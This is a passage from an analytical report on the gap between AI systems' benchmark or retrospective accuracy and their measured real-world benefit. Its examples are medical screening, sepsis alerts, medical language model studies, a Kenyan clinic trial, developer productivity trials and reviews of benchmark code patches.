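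A careful reader of the retrospective evidence might have predicted this. *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation* (Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 studies of stored mammograms. When the AI worked alone in tests with panels of readers, it beat the radiologists in three studies and was significantly worse in two. When radiologists used the AI, their AUROC rose by between 0.028 and 0.115 in all five studies that tested it. The retrospective tests that resembled the eventual use correctly indicated the direction of the prospective results, unlike the more familiar comparisons of AI with radiologists.

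MASAI doesn't cleanly measure a negative performance gap, though, because the 36 systems and the trial's software were mostly different products, and an earlier version of the trial's software was one of the five that did well in the laboratory. The trial also used one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Results elsewhere are encouraging but come from weaker study designs. The European position paper cites two non-randomised studies in which AI-supported screening found 17% and 18% more cancers.

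### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for polyps and removing them. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Researchers can't test the AI well on stored data, or even on the same patient twice, because the doctor removes the polyps during the first examination. That is partly why the field has so many randomised trials.

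The usual endpoint is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Of the 37 gastroenterology trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, 28 showed a significant improvement on the primary endpoint. Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 colonoscopy trials and found a detection rate of 44.0% with AI and 35.9% without. They found no significant increase in advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer.

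So the AI improved the surrogate endpoint without clearly improving the outcome it stands for. Among doctors, a high detection rate is a good sign because careful doctors find more adenomas of every kind, and their patients go on to have fewer bowel cancers. Software that mostly adds small, harmless-looking polyps raises the rate without otherwise making the examination more like a careful doctor's. AI can also make examinations longer. They took significantly longer with AI in 12 of the 32 gastroenterology trials that recorded the time, and significantly less time in two.

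Results from routine use are weaker. Patel and colleagues (2024) pooled eight non-randomised studies covering 9,782 patients and found detection rates of 44% with AI and 38% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratio was 1.11, compared with 1.24 in the randomised trials, though the confidence intervals overlap. Doctors in a trial know that researchers are counting the polyps they find, and they may respond to the software's boxes more diligently than they would in routine practice. Non-randomised studies can also mislead, for example if doctors turn the software on for the patients they find difficult. But even some randomised trials in ordinary settings found little benefit. Han and colleagues list several trials that missed their primary endpoint, including one in American community clinics and one that looked specifically for advanced growths.

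Using the AI may also affect how well doctors perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the boxes may search less carefully without them. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could also explain the fall.

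If the effect is real, a trial that compares examinations with and without AI at a hospital where doctors already use it would measure the AI against doctors who have lost some of their skill. The AI would then appear to help more than it does. The trial could not make the comparison that matters to patients, which is between the hospital now and the same hospital had it never bought the software.

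### Sepsis alerts

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was no better than chance in Michigan when researchers counted only the scores from before doctors began to act, but it did well in a randomised study. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the study, which ran in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland from August to December 2019. Researchers randomly assigned 598 patients to standard care with or without an alert that flagged the patient's record and notified the department's pharmacist.

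The median patient in the alert group received antibiotics 2.3 hours after arriving, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5. Doctors did not use more antibiotics or intravenous fluids overall.

A model that mostly picks up on doctors' suspicions of sepsis can still be useful if the delay in treatment comes after those suspicions. Someone has to order, prepare and give the antibiotic, and a pharmacist who knows that a patient may have sepsis can speed this up. Tarabichi told Case Western Reserve University that assessing the score in isolation was "not reflective of how it would actually be used in the real world".

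The study was small, however, and took place at one hospital. A gain of 1.6 days is also large for antibiotics that arrived 42 minutes sooner, so the true benefit is probably smaller. On the other hand, the same staff treated both groups, so the result could understate the benefit if the alerts made them quicker with everyone.

SCREEN, the largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts, tested a simple rule and used no machine learning. It ran on the wards of five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021, and its analysis included 60,055 admissions. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward started without the alert and the researchers randomly decided when each one switched to it. Until a ward switched, the software ran silently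 there.

According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients on the alert wards died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on the others. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (confidence interval 7% to 23% lower). The two results differ because wards in a stepped-wedge trial switch to the alert at different times, so more of the data from alert wards came from the worst of the pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of patients on the alert wards had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% on the others. By the adjusted estimate, about 3.8% of the patients on the alert wards would have died without the alert.

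That estimate may be right, but it depends on the statistical model. There were also signs of harm. After adjustment, patients on the alert wards had 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or a similar treatment, 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest, and 30% higher odds of *C. difficile* infection. Staff on those wards gave flagged patients more fluids and antibiotics, and the antibiotics could explain the extra infections.

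Studies without randomisation have linked two machine-learning systems to lower mortality. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) at five hospitals, where it flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a risk of death 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after adjustment for how ill they were. But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and they may have been slower when the illness was hard to recognise or the ward had too few staff. Patients in those situations could do worse regardless of the software.

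Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared patients before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced COMPOSER, a deep learning model that alerts nurses. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, the system was associated with a 1.9 percentage point fall in the death rate, a relative reduction of 17%. This design avoids the main problem with the TREWS study because nobody chose which patients got the alert. However, other changes between January 2021 and April 2023, including the pandemic, could also have affected the result.

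Grouping patients by how staff responded can make a useless alert look beneficial. Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will have a cardiac arrest whatever anyone does, 10 of them in the first six hours. At six hours, staff review a random half of the patients who haven't yet had an arrest. The 10 early cases count as unreviewed. The reviewed group has 5 arrests among 495 patients (1.0%), and the unreviewed group has 15 among 505 (3.0%).

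*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a study of 35,627 ward admissions, grouped patients in this way. Among the 2,906 patients with an alert, 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the others. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, but unless they also accounted for arrests that happened before staff could respond, some of the gap could be an artefact of the grouping.

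A better option without randomisation is a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only the higher-scoring group triggers an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is good evidence that the alert caused it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this design to Epic's general deterioration score. For patients near the threshold, the intervention cut the risk of an emergency such as a transfer to intensive care by about 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 20. The method can't show whether patients far above the threshold benefit.

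### When accuracy and benefit come apart

Accurate warnings do not always help. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital warning tools, describes a 2013 randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues, with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but sending them to the nurse manager in real time changed neither outcome. Han and colleagues cite a trial of a system that identified patients with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of stroke. Doctors who received this information did not prescribe more of the blood thinners that prevent strokes.

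In another of their trials, the software estimated which cancer patients were likely to die soon, and oncologists had more conversations with those patients about their wishes. The trial also used behavioural nudges to the doctors, which may have caused much of the increase. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found that successful adoption depended more on how well a tool fitted into a department's records system and daily work than on the accuracy of its algorithm alone.

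A tool can also help by passing on what someone in the hospital already knows. CONCERN is a warning system that applies machine learning to nurses' notes as they enter them. NEJM Journal Watch reports a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use it or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

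Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check and write more often, so the CONCERN algorithm is at least partly detecting their worry. Detecting clinicians' suspicions was label leakage in the Epic sepsis model, but CONCERN shows one group's suspicions to another group that may not know about them. Leaked information can be useful to people who don't already have it, and no retrospective AUROC measures that. A 42% fall in deaths is very large for a warning system, though, so it would still be wise to wait for a second trial.

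Few trials have measured deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) did so with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. The software read heart tracings and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Ong and colleagues pooled trials of decision support based on heart images and found 26% fewer major events such as heart attacks, but they rated the certainty of all their pooled results as low or very low.

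Trials can outlast the version of the software they test, as Fosset and colleagues warned. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) is the protocol for a trial of a display that uses bedside heart monitors to continuously estimate a patient's risk of deterioration. The results, *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (2026), came out four and a half years later. MASAI took nearly five years from the first woman enrolled to the final paper, and by then the maker of its software had moved from version 1.7 to version 2.1.

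A forecast of the new version's benefit might start from its scores on stored images, which improved only for cancers that radiologists had already found. In the retrospective study that compared the two versions, the share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Among interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share was 45.0% for the old version and 44.5% for the new one.

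## Language models: examination scores and work with patients and doctors

Most of the AI tools in those trials answer one fixed question, such as whether a mammogram looks suspicious. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text, so the same model can answer medical exam questions, explain symptoms to a patient and check a doctor's notes. Forecasters who extend benchmark trends mostly follow these models, so the medical evidence about them is especially relevant, though most of it still comes from written tests.

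### Examination scores

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review, found 39 medical benchmarks for language models up to August 2025. Of these, 21 test knowledge, 15 imitate clinical practice and three do both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, close to or above the average physician's score. They scored 45% to 69% on the practice benchmarks.

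Subtracting one range from the other would be a mistake. HealthBench, one of the practice benchmarks, grades 5,000 simulated conversations against criteria that physicians wrote, so a score of 60% there can't be compared directly with 85% in an examination. The review also cites a closer comparison, in which models diagnosed 82% of cases correctly from a written summary but 62.7% when the same kind of information came out in a conversation.

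The practice benchmarks are also retrospective. An earlier survey of 761 evaluations of medical language models, which the review cites, found that only 5% used data from real patient care. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support systems* (Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of language models to advise clinicians as in early pilots, with few randomised trials.

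### Checking an examination against hospital records

Examinations are a reasonable test of people partly because someone who passes has usually also spent years on hospital wards. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no good reason to assume the same scores mean the same thing for a language model. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Alaa and colleagues checked the construct validity of MedQA, a widely used benchmark built from licensing examination questions.

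In one study, researchers used MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten notes in which a doctor had written that drug or diagnosis in the plan for a patient. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the matching patients.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital records | Records, when the model got the matching question right |
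|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the records than on MedQA. The ranking also changed, and Llama 3 went from sixth of seven on MedQA to first on the records. The correlation between the first two columns is close to zero. A model's accuracy on the matching patients was only 1 to 14 percentage points higher when it had answered the question correctly, so a correct answer was weak evidence that it could apply the same knowledge to a real note.

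The drop is hard to interpret. Unlike a hospital note, MedQA lists possible answers, and all the models did worse on it when the researchers added more options. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which may reflect caution more than a lack of knowledge. Matching on the answer is also crude, since two patients with the same diagnosis can present very different problems. Alaa and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and seven models are too few to show that MedQA never predicts performance on records. Still, a hospital that chose among these seven by MedQA score would have made a poor choice.

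A benchmark can also mislead because it has the wrong mix of questions. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used a language model to classify 18,707 health questions from six public benchmarks for consumer chatbots. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

| | Share of benchmark questions | Share of US office visits to physicians |
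|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions and suicidal thoughts in 0.39%. Only nine of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts came from the newer benchmarks, which were built around conversations and wearable devices. Nearly 92% of questions consisted of a single message.

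The mix of questions affects a model's overall score just as the proportion of large tumours affects a mammography model's sensitivity. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about chronic disease and 90% of all others. It would score 88% on a benchmark where 5.5% of the questions concern chronic disease, but 78% if that share were 39%, as it is in doctors' offices.

Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether models do worse on the neglected topics. Visits to doctors are also an imperfect target, since people may ask a chatbot about things they would never book an appointment for. The shares for children (6.4%) and people over 65 (4.6%) are probably underestimates, because a question counted only if it indicated the person's age.

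### When the model has to ask

An examination question normally supplies all the facts needed to answer it, whereas a doctor starts with a complaint and decides what to ask, examine and test. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) measured the effect of this difference by giving ten general language models the same cases in two forms. In one, the model saw the complete case. In the other, it saw only how the patient first presented and had to request further facts one at a time from a simulated record.

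| Model | Complete case | Has to ask | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 84.9% | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.4% | 75.3% | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.6% | 63.0% | 29.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 91.3% | 69.6% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90.9% | 73.2% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.8% | 70.0% | 20.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 88.7% | 81.0% | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.6% | 70.9% | 17.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 85.9% | 78.3% | 7.6 |
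| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.1% | 71.4% | 12.7 |

Across all 798 model-case pairs, accuracy averaged 91.0% when the model had the complete case and 74.2% when it had to ask for information. DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-best score with complete cases and the worst without them, while Grok 4.6 rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.03. Each model faced only 63 to 92 cases, so chance could easily move its score by ten points, and some of these changes in rank are noise.

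The 91.0% covers only cases that met the experiment's eligibility rules, so it does not estimate how often these models diagnose patients correctly. DeepSeek V3.2, which Ling used for the main experiment, solved 59.4% of the full set of 320 cases when given all the information in each case.

The main experiment used 181 cases that DeepSeek V3.2 had solved with complete information, so ignorance of the disease can't explain a failure there. The model diagnosed 33.1% of the cases correctly after three requests and 42.0% after six. Ling then showed the model each complete case, without the diagnosis, and had it pick the most useful facts. A fresh run that saw only the first three of those facts was right 73.5% of the time.

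Part of the 40-point difference arose because many requests gave the model nothing new. Of 1,086 requests, 58.7% produced a new fact, 25.3% produced one the model already had, and 16.0% matched nothing in the record. Three requests therefore yielded about two new facts on average. When Ling cut the hand-picked facts to the same number, accuracy was still 63.0%, so about three-quarters of the difference came from which facts the model obtained, and the rest from how many. In 64.6% of cases, the model made six requests without obtaining the fact that it ranked as most useful once it could see everything.

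One patient was a 22-year-old man with a painful, swollen ring finger. He had torn a tendon by catching the finger in someone's shirt, an injury known as jersey finger. The model asked about swelling, tenderness, blood tests and an X-ray, then diagnosed an infection. When shown the whole case, it ranked catching the finger in the shirt first among the details and being unable to bend the fingertip second. A fresh run then diagnosed the injury correctly.

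But the model's sixth request was about an injury. The simulated record works by matching words, and it returned nothing. A request for blood tests returned the patient's blood pressure. A real patient would probably have mentioned the shirt, so the experiment overstates how much a model would miss in a consultation. The comparison with hand-picked facts is also biased, because a model given a revealing scan result doesn't have to work out that the scan was worth ordering. Ling treats the hindsight score as a reference point and does not claim that any method could reach it without seeing the results first.

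The drop between the two forms of the test resembles the infrastructure shift in the *C. difficile* study but looks much larger, though the two studies used different measures. Some of the drop looks fixable, since a questioning strategy called REFINE raised accuracy by 14.5 points over the standard strategy on 200 cases from a different benchmark.

### Members of the public

A person with symptoms who consults a chatbot has to supply the facts and then act sensibly on the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

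The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario, looked for help, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 answers.

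Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which used a search engine instead, chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

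The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% is probably exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. This scoring favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. List length gave no advantage when the task was to choose one of five actions, and there the models' lead over their users was at least 12 points, compared with more than 60 for naming conditions. The choice of action also matters more to patients, who can get to the right hospital without knowing the name of their disease.

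The transcripts allow a rough account of where the information went.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 points were lost before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 more between that mention and the participant's answer. The researchers read 30 conversations closely to see why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

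Models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants sent similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. One participant, asked to explain their choice, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

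Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They compared each model's score on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios with how well its users had done. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

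The researchers then replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. The simulation reproduced more than half of the drop from the models' own scores to the human participants' scores for naming conditions, but none of the drop for choosing an action, where the models alone had scored 56.3%.

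The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. If it had succeeded, real people would have scored about ten points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for the conditions. They are imprecise, with only ten scenarios per model, but they give no reason to trust the simulation. Simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right action or none did.

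Participants in the experiment were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms. Someone who is really ill can describe what they feel, including details that a written scenario leaves out, and may also try harder. The data come from August to October 2024, and the three models are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues say that newer models will probably do better on benchmarks, but that it's unclear whether their users will too. The more recent models in Ling's study still lost accuracy when they had to gather information themselves, which suggests that the first of the two losses persists. Neither study shows whether newer models are better at getting a layperson to act on good advice.

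### Doctors

Doctors know which facts matter and can judge a suggestion, so they should get more out of a model than the public does. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in late 2023 with 50 American physicians. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Each had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so the model can't have seen them in training.

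Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score per case was 76% in the GPT-4 group and 74% in the other group, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 on its own had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

A forecaster who had seen only the 92% and the 74% would have expected the model to help doctors a lot. It didn't, possibly because the physicians wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined theirs over several attempts, and because more than half of the physicians used chatbots less than once a month or not at all. Physicians who used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points and the others gained nothing, but the confidence interval for the frequent users ran from −7 to 16.

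The scoring also favoured the model. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 points, while listing findings for and against each of three possible diagnoses earned up to 12. A language model can write out such a list in full in seconds, whereas the physicians spent a median of around nine minutes on each case. Some of the model's lead may therefore reflect thorough writing rather than better diagnosis. On the final diagnosis alone, the physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, but the interval (0.9 to 4.0) is consistent with no effect. The 92% also rests on only 18 answers, three for each case, and clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in those cases.

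AI assistance has worked better in some other medical tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians working with AI and found that it improved performance in tasks such as finding cancers on mammograms, but not in open-ended diagnosis. The finding on open-ended diagnosis rests on a single trial, by Goh and colleagues, partly because the review excluded preprints. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas a physician given an argument for an unexpected diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning to know whether it's right.

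Doctors can also trust a model too much. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI. If doctors ignore good advice in one setting and follow bad advice in another, the accuracy of a doctor working with a model can't be worked out from the accuracy of each alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone. Documentation improved with AI, but about 26% to 36% of the output contained factual errors. In the three studies that measured time, clinicians who used AI were no faster.

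### Penda Health in Kenya

The experiments with the public and with American physicians used written cases. The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do in the United States. Penda first tried software that showed rule-based reminders, but it couldn't cope with the variety of cases its staff see. Penda then tried an early language model assistant. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda concluded that the assistant needed to step in at key points in a visit without overwhelming staff with alerts.

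AI Consult checks the clinician's notes during the visit. The clinician doesn't have to decide to consult a chatbot or work out what to ask it, so it avoids a problem that may have held back the physicians in the American trial. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that in a study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

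Penda and outside researchers then ran a randomised trial to see whether AI Consult helped patients. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics saw 9,691 patients, with about half the officers using the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. An independent review of adverse events found no sign of harm. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool also improved the quality of the officers' notes and recommendations.

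The tool improved what clinicians did in both studies, but the trial could not show that it improved patients' outcomes. This is fairly weak evidence against a benefit, because so few patients in either group had a treatment failure. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.6% would take about 17,000 patients in each group, and more after allowing for each officer treating many patients. A realistic benefit might be smaller still. If a third of treatment failures came from diagnostic errors and the tool prevented 16% of those errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%, and a trial would need more than 250,000 patients in each group to detect the difference.

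Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound, a possible sign of a birth defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said, crediting the tool. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started treatment. If she had missed it, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

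## Field results outside medicine: software, paid work and mathematics

Software is a good place to look for the gap between retrospective and prospective results in general AI models. Many of the benchmarks forecasters use test software skills, and METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, has also run randomised trials with working programmers.

### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid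 AI use. The trial covered 246 tasks that took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers had to list their jobs before the random draw because AI can inflate other measures of output. In this trial they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, which would look like a gain in a study that counted lines. Becker and colleagues measured time instead:

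change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The jobs took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. Their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated at about 0.6 with the real times, so they judged the work itself fairly well but misjudged how AI affected their speed.

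Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and old, and the model lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them. The model's code was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

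Studies with simpler tasks had found large gains. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same task and found that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide confidence interval. An earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite found a 56% speed-up on writing a very basic web server. So the gain shrank, and then reversed, as the tasks came closer to ordinary work. But the developers and tools also differed between studies, and the slowdown was measured in only 16 people, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

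### Why the follow-up could not settle it

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

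Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part in METR's study. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

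A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers leave out the jobs where it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten jobs that each take two hours by hand, with AI saving 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. Over all ten jobs, AI cuts the work from 20 hours to 15.7, a saving of 21.5%. If the developer keeps the three jobs with the largest savings out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. A drug trial would have the same problem if the patients who expected to gain most refused to enrol because they might get the placebo.

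Selection also affected the 2025 trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large open-ended ones. The trial may therefore slightly overstate how much AI slowed developers in early 2025. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the later data, assumed high speed-ups for the missing tasks and developers to see how much selection might conceal, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

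Other methods also have weaknesses. In a report on a survey of AI users, METR notes that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately and that data from everyday use also suffer from selection effects. There is therefore no reliable estimate of how much the tools of late 2026 speed up experienced developers.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code by running automated tests. In an open-source project, a maintainer reads the code and decides whether to merge it into the official version. METR (2026) compared the two standards by asking four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change.

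They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. With this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. Without it the difference was 35 points, so nearly a third of the raw gap came from maintainers being stricter, or less consistent, than the original reviewers. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the model-written changes that passed the tests.

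Some of the rejected code didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The rest was of poor quality, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Human programmers normally get comments and try again, while the models had one attempt, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest models in the sample are from late 2025.

OpenAI points out that tests can also fail a solution that works, because programmers write a project's tests to check one particular change and the model may have solved the problem differently. METR found this for only 1 of the 27 problems where maintainers reviewed failed changes. In this sample, at least, the tests' errors mostly favoured the models.

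The trend in the gap matters more to a forecaster than its size, because a forecaster can subtract a constant gap. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in one of the three projects the maintainers' rate rose faster than the benchmark score. METR calls this weak evidence that the gap is widening. It is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' finding that models improve at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

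### Rewriting whole programs

By 2026, agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, had completed jobs much larger than any in these studies. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, converted the Bun project, about 535,000 lines of code, to Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. He or she put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

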